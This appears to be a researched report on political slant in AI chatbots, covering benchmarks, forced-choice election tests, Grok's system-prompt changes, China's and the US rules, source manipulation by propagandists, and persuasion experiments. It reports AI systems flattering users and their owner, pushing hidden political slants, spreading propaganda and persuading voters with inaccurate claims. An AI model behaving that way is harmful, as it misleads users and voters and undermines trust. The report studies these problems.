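For its November 2025 test, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for similar help from opposing political perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two replies matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

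Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic regards as about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The comparison was not quite fair to GPT-5, because Anthropic ran it without a system prompt but gave Claude one that includes instructions on political balance. However, Gemini also ran without a system prompt and scored highest.

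Anthropic used its own model to grade its products, which invites suspicion, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of the pairs they both judged. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time, so people also differ over what counts as equal treatment. But the two models may agree because they make the same mistakes. The test also covered mainly American politics and only the first reply in a conversation.

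OpenAI published its own evaluation in October 2025, which Pradhan and colleagues describe as asking a model slanted versions of the same question. They object that neither company first finds out which side the model would choose if forced to. A model could therefore score well either because it has no political lean or because it sets its lean aside.

### Short answers and questionnaires

In June 2026, The Washington Post put questions on divisive issues to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek (a Chinese chatbot) and Arya (from the social network Gab). According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions*, ChatGPT's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time. Gemini gave both left- and right-leaning arguments in more than 90% of its answers.

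OpenAI's model did much worse in the Post's test than in Anthropic's, even allowing for the different versions. One explanation is that a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still take a side when nobody tells it which to argue. But the Post looked only at short answers, which leave little room for a second point of view. The result also depends on the questions, since an accurate answer will count as left-leaning wherever the research supports the left's position.

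Questionnaires that place people on a political scale have given similar results for chatbots for years. In *Invisible Coalition Partner*, Barmettler (2026) tested 66 models from 27 families and found that they converged on a centre-left position. He then asked models how they would vote in actual Swiss referendums, and their answers did not show the same leftward lean. Grok and Mistral voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether the left or the right backed them. Voting no this often would look conservative on a ballot made up mostly of left-wing proposals.

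Some models' answers depended more on the language of the question than on the politics of the proposal. Mistral approved 17% of the proposals when Barmettler asked in German and 82% when he asked in Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. GPT-5.4's answers were 98% consistent across languages. A single score from an English questionnaire would not show either result.

### Which candidate a model names

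The percentages in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) come from a test that Convovo, a research team, ran on 21 October. Convovo used the models through their APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software connects to, rather than through the consumer apps. It named a congressional or governor's race, asked whom to vote for, and told the model to name one candidate and not to hedge or merely describe both sides. It did not list the candidates, so the models had to search the web for them. Each model answered three times for each of 479 races.

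林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts from Convovo's published data:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, the favoured party | 1,082 Democrats (97.4%) | 952 Republicans (91.7%) |
| Favoured party as a share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

Even when told not to evade the question, one model refused about a fifth of the time and the other about a quarter. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both declined to answer. OpenAI responded that tests through the API do not represent what people experience in ChatGPT. Even through the API, the models may have received hidden instructions. Each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens, or fragments of text, that Convovo had not written and could not read.

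In a follow-up test, Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo changed two things at once, it is unclear whether Grok's earlier willingness to choose depended on the search or on not seeing party labels in the question.

The search results might also explain some of the preference for one party. IBTimes UK reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while OpenAI's model relied on Wikipedia and on publishers that have deals with OpenAI. But *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced five models' searches on Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on the *New York Times*, which is not a conservative source. A model can retrieve one kind of source and cite another, and it can recommend a Republican even after retrieving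 articles from a liberal newspaper.

Convovo's imaginary voter revealed nothing about herself, but when voters state their views, models mostly respond to those. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models profiles of invented voters before Japan's lower house election in February 2026 and collected 36,300 party recommendations. Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, reports that changing a voter's policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7 points.

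Detailed voter profiles don't guarantee even-handed recommendations, though. In a Danish experiment, researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a political quiz. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never made the Conservatives or Venstre, both established parties of the right, their first choice. This pattern could lose a party votes even though it doesn't lean left or right.

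### Advice to users who already lean one way

Pradhan and colleagues' study of six models comes closest to showing how the side a model takes affects the help it gives. All six could argue either side of a question when asked, but they differed when a user who leaned one way wanted help thinking it through. The researchers used two measures to separate the model's influence from the user's.

The researchers asked each model six times to choose a side to determine its pick. They then started new conversations in which the user leaned towards that pick or against it. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 (full support for the opposite side) to +4 (full support for the pick). The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98, though the researchers did not check them against human ratings.

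Call the reply's score *a* when the user leans towards the model's pick and *b* when the user leans against it. The measures are

own influence = (a + b) / 2

user's influence = (a − b) / 2

For example, Grok 4.6 opposed large-scale cancellation of student debt whichever side the user took. It replied to a user who favoured cancellation, "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale." Its reply to a user who opposed cancellation also began with "No" and attacked the policy. Both replies scored +4, so Grok's own influence was (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 and the user's was (4 − 4) / 2 = 0. If a model had backed each user completely, the scores would have been +4 and −4, so its own influence would have been 0 and the user's 4. Two balanced replies would give zero on both measures.

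The table shows the averages for the 50 policy questions. Adding the two measures gives the average reply to users who share the model's pick, and subtracting the user's influence from the model's own influence gives the average reply to users who oppose it.

| Model | Own influence | User's influence | Average reply if the user shares the pick | Average reply if the user opposes it | Replies without a verdict |
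|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

GPT, Ministral and Qwen strongly supported nearly everyone, while Claude and Muse gave little support to anyone. On student debt, for example, Claude offered to test the user's view rather than reinforce it, then set out the best case for that view.

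Pradhan and colleagues say that Grok "overrides" the user, but its average reply to people who disagreed with it was close to neutral. Since Grok reached a verdict in 97% of its replies, that average must combine answers like the one on student debt with others that sided with the user. Grok firmly supported people who agreed with it but, on average, gave no support to those who disagreed. Its replies therefore still favour one side consistently, and a developer with many users could shift opinion that way. By contrast, a model that backs everyone's existing view pushes tenants and landlords further apart but does not favour either group.

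These measures show how hard a model pushes towards its own pick, but not whether it pushes to the left or to the right. They also come from conversations in which the user says that someone has asked her the question. When she has to make the decision herself, her influence on the reply falls by half a point on average across all subjects, while the model's stays about the same. The models pushed least on policy and hardest on moral dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement.

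Across all five subjects, not just policy, 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position disclosed no view of the model's own. Claude disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, GPT in 9%, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

The 85% probably overstates how much disagreement the models hid. Models criticised 46% of users who opposed their pick and 16% of users who shared it, so about a quarter of the critical replies (16 / 62) came from a model that had picked the user's side and had no opposing view to disclose. The classifiers also counted a flat "No" as undisclosed unless the model presented it as its own opinion. A user who gets a flat "No" from Grok can see that it disagrees with her, though she may mistake its verdict for an established fact. Slanted advice that looks balanced is harder to notice. When asked whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several,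 Claude told both users it would look critically at their view, then favoured a single repository in both replies.

### Answers that follow the user's politics

Users in Pradhan and colleagues' study stated their political leaning, but users can also reveal it indirectly, through their word choice or assumptions. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signals change the answers of ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

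In one part of the experiment, the researchers asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for example with "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The wording moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, always towards the side whose words the question used. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs among the seven models whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% among the three closed models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When the closed models could answer in their own words, the figure was 1.2%.

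Assumptions built into the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. Answers about immigration differed depending on whether the user first mentioned pressure on public services or economic growth. Some of this is reasonable, since a reply that discusses the user's premise will sound closer to it.

The researchers also placed a short biography of the user before each question. Describing the user as liberal rather than conservative shifted GPT-6 Luna's stance by 0.68 points, Claude Haiku 5.5's by 0.61, and the other models' by up to 1.48. Race, gender, age and education had far smaller effects. The shifts are probably smaller in ordinary conversations, because the experiment used multiple-choice questions and the biography stated the user's ideology outright. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of these questions, and failed to answer more often when the biography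 suggested a conservative user.

An older study found a similar weakness in models answering questions about the 2024 campaign, which were "sensitive to steering" (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

To find out how much this matters in practice, researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) ran tests on the accounts of 160 real ChatGPT users in the last four days before the midterms. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the audit. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answers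 differently each time, so the repeats let the researchers check that memory changed the answers more than chance did.

Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on. On average, turning memory on moved answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on this scale.

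The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an earlier version of them, which reported a difference in how answers cited government websites, but a week later the researchers said they had found no substantial differences in sources.

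The effect is much smaller than the one Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured, probably because ChatGPT had to infer people's politics from old conversations and could answer at length. The audit may miss some personalisation, since ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. It measured only what memory adds, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT leans the same way for everybody.

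### What forced choices reveal about ordinary answers

Forcing a model to choose between two candidates shows which way it leans but exaggerates how strongly. A model that rates every Democrat 51 out of 100 and every Republican 49 will choose the Democrat every time, and so will a model that rates them 90 and 10. Convovo's 97% and 92% therefore show that the models' preferences were consistent across races, but not how strong they were.

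However, the preferences are not just products of the question. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Ministral, a model that follows its users' politics almost perfectly. Using only that activity, the classifier predicted which side Ministral would pick on policy questions with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for guessing.

But the strength of a model's forced choices is a poor guide to how hard it will push a view on users. On policy questions, Muse's picks were nearly as emphatic as Grok's (3.03 against 3.37, out of 4), yet its own influence on advice was 0.04, compared with Grok's 1.52. Muse did not state a view in any of its 282 policy replies. The developer's training determines how much of a model's lean reaches the user, and a forced choice bypasses much of that training.

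Forced choices through an API matter more directly for businesses that build their own services on these models. If someone asks such a service to choose a candidate, it could give an answer like those in Convovo's test, unless the business has added its own restrictions. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same request, so their users are more likely to encounter a slant in what an answer emphasises, which a forced-choice test cannot measure.

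An audit like CITP's can detect that kind of slant, but CITP asked about Senate races and national politics, which voters can learn about from many other sources. None of these studies tested the answers that the consumer apps give Americans about county judges or local ballot measures, for which a chatbot may be the only source a voter consults.

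## Who has steered chatbots' answers on purpose?

The clearest cases involve Grok, xAI's chatbot. In 2025, xAI staff repeatedly changed its instructions on political subjects, sometimes after the company's owner, Elon Musk, had complained about an answer. China's government requires chatbots to follow its political line, and the US government sets conditions for the models it buys. Campaigns, propagandists and advertisers try to influence the sources that chatbots read. None of the reports on these cases measured whether anyone's opinions changed.

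Training can slant a chatbot's answers by accident, so a slanted answer does not prove that anyone intended it. An instruction in the system prompt is much better evidence of intent, since somebody had to write it. But the instruction may not show who asked for it, and an owner's known opinions don't prove that the owner did.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. When Fortune's journalists asked Grok about Musk, it replied that he "amplifies disinformation", so either xAI had already removed the instruction or it did not work.

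The better-known incident came three months later, on 14 May. For a few hours, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, kept answering unrelated questions with claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

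xAI reversed the change and said that whoever made it had bypassed its normal review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company did not say what had happened to the staff responsible.

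Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise the subject, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. That reply alone would be weak evidence, because a language model can describe its instructions plausibly but falsely. But xAI confirmed that the instruction existed, so somebody meant to change the answers. Musk had previously accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", which made him an obvious suspect, but no public evidence shows that he ordered the change.

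The same week, Grok also questioned how many people died in the Holocaust. xAI had not said whether the same change caused this, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Users quickly noticed Grok's replies about South Africa because the replies were public and unrelated to the questions. An instruction to merely emphasise attacks on white farmers, and only when users asked about South Africa, might have lasted much longer.

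### Changes after Musk's complaints

Musk has often objected to Grok's answers in public. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, the answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of his main concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

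In June 2025, a user complained that Grok had called right-wing political violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence. Several studies support that claim, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to correct it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the changes that followed:

| Date in 2025 | Instructions | Answer given by that version |
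|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Those in use before the June complaint | Would not say which side had been more violent "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Give "politically incorrect" answers | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| 8 July | xAI withdraws the "politically incorrect" instruction | There are "potentially infinite" genders |
| 11 July | Be more independent and do "not blindly trust" mainstream media | There are only two genders |
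| 15 July | xAI restores the "politically incorrect" instruction | Not reported |

The withdrawal on 8 July followed posts in which Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had been active for about 16 hours. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that models don't understand their system prompts precisely, and that the changes seemed to have made Grok more likely to reproduce toxic text from its training data.

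The New York Times measured the effect of the instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters used the API and system prompts that xAI had published at different times. Under the 11 July prompt, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

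The shift probably came from the instructions and not from retraining, because the reporters changed the instructions between tests. They also tested a version sold to businesses that lacked these instructions, and its answers were more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Musk's posts show that he wanted particular answers to change, but it is less certain that he approved the wording of each new prompt. The instructions were also vague. "Politically incorrect" does not specify a position on abortion or taxes, which may be why some answers moved away from what Musk wanted. Later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

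During the same period, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Grok's instructions at the time were to assume that some information from the media was biased. A developer can thus shift answers by telling the model which sources to doubt, without stating any political position.

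### Cases where intent is unclear

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, as described in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). Reporters for AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) saw it do the same when they asked whether humans should colonise Mars.

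Willison found no instruction to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok treated Musk's opinions as relevant to its own because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the system prompt. If that explanation is right, nobody set out to make Grok follow Musk's views. But while the behaviour lasted, Musk could have changed Grok's answers to some questions by posting on X.

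In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. Musk said people had manipulated it through "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make a chatbot misbehave. But Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that many of the questions seemed straightforward, and that the praise began around the time of an update to Grok 4.1. The posts were deleted, and xAI did not explain why. The update may have caused the flattery, but the timing doesn't show that anyone intended it.

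Convovo's test before the 2026 midterms, in which Grok mostly chose Republicans, leaves a similar gap. Grok's answers referred to a conservative Christian voter guide 39% of the time, to the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, 23% of the time, and to X 41% of the time, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). In a smaller test of 30 races without web search, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, while OpenAI's model still picked the Democrat in 24. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the research, concluded that the choices of OpenAI's model came largely from its training, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found.

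The hidden text in requests to Grok might have included instructions about sources, or it might equally have been routine directions for using the search tool. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond in time for publication. Musk has given Republican candidates more than $445 million, which is a motive but not evidence of an instruction. The near-unanimous preference for Democrats in OpenAI's model also doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI asked for it.

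In a speech on 1 December 2026, US Vice President JD Vance went further and accused the creators of nearly every major AI model of building their secular, progressive views into its answers (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance made a possible exception for Musk, the one owner who has been caught doing this. Questionnaires and forced-choice tests do suggest that most models lean left, but the documented instructions from inside a developer mostly pushed Grok to the right.

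Grok may dominate the record partly because it is unusually easy to observe. It answers in public on X, Musk posts his complaints there, and xAI has published many of its system prompts. A developer that quietly changed its training data would leave much less evidence. Velez and colleagues suggest that AI companies are more likely to promote policies they have a stake in, such as universal basic income, than to take sides on abortion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI. That gives OpenAI a possible motive, but there is no evidence that it has slanted ChatGPT's answers on the subject.

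### China's content rules

China regulates the political content of chatbots directly. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, services open to the public must uphold "core socialist values". They must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or that undermines national unity.

A technical standard from 2024 turned these principles into a test. Developers had to keep a list of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and show that it refused at least 95% of them. They also needed a second list of questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. The model could refuse no more than 5% of those, so a developer could not comply simply by blocking everything that sounded political.

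The Chinese government's published rules make its intent clear, but their effect is harder to isolate. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, and training on text from China's censored internet could produce part of the difference even if developers did nothing else. Bladon and Bent found that Alibaba's Qwen came to favour China during post-training, which is consistent with the rules having an effect but doesn't show that they caused the change.

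The rules apply to services for the public in China, but they can affect people elsewhere because DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models. Refusals learned in training come with the download, though filters on a Chinese website do not. Foreign companies can undo some of this training. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. A business that uses the original model may unknowingly pass on its omissions.

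### The US order on "woke AI"

The American rules are much narrower, since they cover only models that federal agencies buy. President Trump signed the order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. In it, he blamed principles of diversity, equity and inclusion for "the suppression or distortion of factual information", according to MeriTalk. According to Lawfare, agencies use language models to deliver benefits and services, improve communications and summarise reports. A slanted model could therefore affect how the government treats people as well as what they read.

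That December, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out two requirements. The first is "truth-seeking", which means models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

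Because of this exception, the rule is partly about secrecy. A hidden instruction like the one behind Grok's South Africa replies would break it, while an instruction that users can easily read might not. A model that leaned to one side by accident would not violate the ban on intentional judgements, but an agency could still object that it was not the "neutral, nonpartisan" tool the order requires.

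Agencies must ask sellers for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For more sensitive uses, they can also request the system prompt, the results of bias tests, and details of training outside the United States. They can ask about any changes made to satisfy another government, which could reveal the effects of China's rules. Agencies should generally avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

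If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires on 11 December 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The Department of Energy carried out the guidance through *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff in May. The requirements do not apply to national security systems, and agencies do not have to apply them in full when using free open-source models.

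It is not clear that the order has changed any chatbot's answers. Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness in November 2025, while White House officials were accusing the company of liberal bias. But Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) originally got this timeline wrong, and Fortune corrected it. The pressure may still have influenced what Anthropic published and when. To find an effect on answers, researchers would have to compare models from before and after the order, and separate its influence from that of other changes developers made in the meantime.

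State officials have applied pressure too. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested the answers might violate the state's consumer protection law. Such a ranking is an opinion, so a state that punished companies for it would be deciding which opinions about a politician a chatbot may express.

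### For and against government rules

A government has good reasons to care about slant in the models it buys. An official who uses a chatbot to explain benefits to the public speaks for the state, and should not pass on a company's hidden political message. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company the way they can remove a government. As a large customer, a government can also obtain information that outside researchers cannot, including system prompts and the results of internal tests.

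The objection to such rules is that they replace one source of influence with another. Someone has to decide which judgements are "ideological dogmas", and the Trump administration had already named diversity programmes as an example. A developer that doesn't know how officials will interpret the phrase may avoid anything they might dislike. It may also make the same changes for everybody, because maintaining a separate model for the government costs money. A rule about federal purchases could then change what ordinary users read, even though no law requires that change. The next administration could keep the wording and apply it to different views.

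*Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the vice president regards biased models as a threat to free speech. Political pressure on developers can also threaten free speech, particularly if officials criticise only companies whose owners oppose them.

The requirements to disclose system prompts and test results are easier to defend than the neutrality principle, because officials can check whether a company has handed over a document without deciding what a fair answer about immigration would be. But these documents go to agencies, and ordinary users benefit only if the developer or the government publishes them. China has no comparable safeguard, since its government both sets the political line and checks that chatbots follow it.

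### Campaigns, propagandists and advertisers

People outside a company can also influence its chatbot by writing material that it later reads. Candidates have a reason to try, because some voters use chatbots to choose between them. Robert Siebelink, a Californian voter faced with 61 candidates for governor in 2026, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked who fitted his values. Claude helped him narrow the choice to two Democrats in half an hour, according to The New Republic. The New York Times reported in July that campaigns were trying to change what chatbots say about their candidates.

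Some of this is harmless. A campaign that publishes a clear account of its candidate's housing policy makes an accurate answer more likely. It becomes a problem when publishers hide who wrote a page or why. In September 2026, Politico Magazine described chatbots citing partisan sites as though they were neutral news outlets. A user who sees such a citation may think an independent journalist has checked the claim. The voter guide that Grok cited so often is different because a reader who opens it may recognise its point of view.

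States have tried something similar on a larger scale. Russia's Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin claims on websites in many languages. These sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect the network is meant to get the claims into chatbots' training text and search results. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests.

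Other researchers found that chatbots repeated Russian disinformation much less often. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), chatbots did so in 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%. The researchers attribute these cases mainly to a shortage of reliable pages on the subject, not to successful manipulation. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference between the two results, since a chatbot asked about an obscure false story has few other pages to read. Neither test shows that the network's owners changed what a model learned in training, because the chatbots could have found the pages through a web search.

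Advertisers mostly want sales rather than votes, but they also try to steer chatbots' answers. Companies now pay consultants to make chatbots mention their products more often, much as they have long paid to rise in search results. They can also openly pay developers for advertisements. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not show them near political topics. An advertiser that could buy a favourable sentence inside an answer would have far more influence, because the user would take it for the chatbot's own assessment.

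All these outsiders depend on which sources the developer allows. Suppose 40 pages discuss a city's rent control measure, and a landlords' group publishes 60 more. If a chatbot picked five pages at random, it would read three of the group's pages on average. If its developer allowed only established news outlets and public records, the chatbot would read none of the group's pages.

Outsiders therefore have the best chance of steering chatbots' answers on subjects that few others write about, such as a race for county judge. A presidential campaign has to compete with thousands of news articles, but a few new pages may be most of what exists about a local candidate. Even on those subjects, the developer can exclude a site, rank it lower or tell the model to treat it as unreliable.

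Developers' agreements with publishers also affect whose work chatbots use. News Corp negotiated a licence with OpenAI, but Sadeddine and colleagues point out that a small newspaper or blogger could hardly do the same with every large AI company. A chatbot that relies on licensed publishers may be harder for propagandists to influence, but it may also miss events that only a small newspaper covered, such as a council meeting. And a developer that excludes partisan sites has to decide which sites are partisan, so protecting its chatbot from outside influence gives the developer more control over the answers.

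## How far can one persuasive conversation move people?

In experiments where a chatbot openly argued for one side of the topic under discussion, about ten minutes of conversation typically moved people's opinion of a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift faded within months. Opinions of US presidential candidates moved much less in these experiments.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, three in all, with adults in the United Kingdom. It reports 76,977 participants, but a scholar's notes on the published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, give 42,357, probably because many people took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with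 one of 19 AI models, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

Across all versions of the chatbot, average agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group, which does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

Some participants read only a 200-word message written by a model. Conversations moved people about 3 points more than messages did with GPT-4o (41% more) and about 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more), so the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the model and the format.

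### Candidates and ballot measures

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before national elections in three countries. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that favoured one of the two leading candidates. The table compares people who talked to opposing chatbots, because the study had no control group. The Canadian and Polish effects cover only the participants who used the standard version of the chatbot.

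| Election | Participants | Gap in preference between the groups (0–100 scale) | Extra share voting for the more liberal candidate | Extra share voting for the more conservative candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris, 3.1% | Trump, 2.2% |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney, 8.4% | Poilievre, 9.8% |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski, 9.5% | Nawrocki, 6.3% |

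Each chatbot accounts for only part of these gaps, because the two groups heard opposite arguments. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants planning to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. These are still large effects for a presidential campaign. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

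The effects were larger in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot that favoured legalisation ended up 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents in a control group. With only 99 people in this comparison, the true effect could be from 6 to 24 points. Among people without strong views, those who talked to a chatbot that favoured legalisation ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one that opposed it. Voters had probably heard far fewer arguments about psychedelic drugs than about Trump, so the larger effects support the concern that chatbots may have most influence on contests that get little news coverage.

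The researchers questioned the American participants again more than a month later. People who had changed their minds about the candidates kept about a third of the change. Because answers also shift for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, the share of the chatbot's effect that lasted may differ from this figure. A direct comparison of the two groups suggested that 26% of the effect remained, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

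According to Vargiu and Nai, most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries claims supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those supporting left-leaning ones. Part of this difference may come from the grading, because the AI model that rated the American claims sometimes penalised opinions as well as errors. For example, it gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, partly for being subjective. Other low scores were for clear mistakes, such as telling a voter that Harris supported Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan she had dropped.

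### Compared with adverts and expert persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign advert. In August 2025, a video of up to a minute raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. They had more time to make their case, typically writing about 600 words in a conversation.

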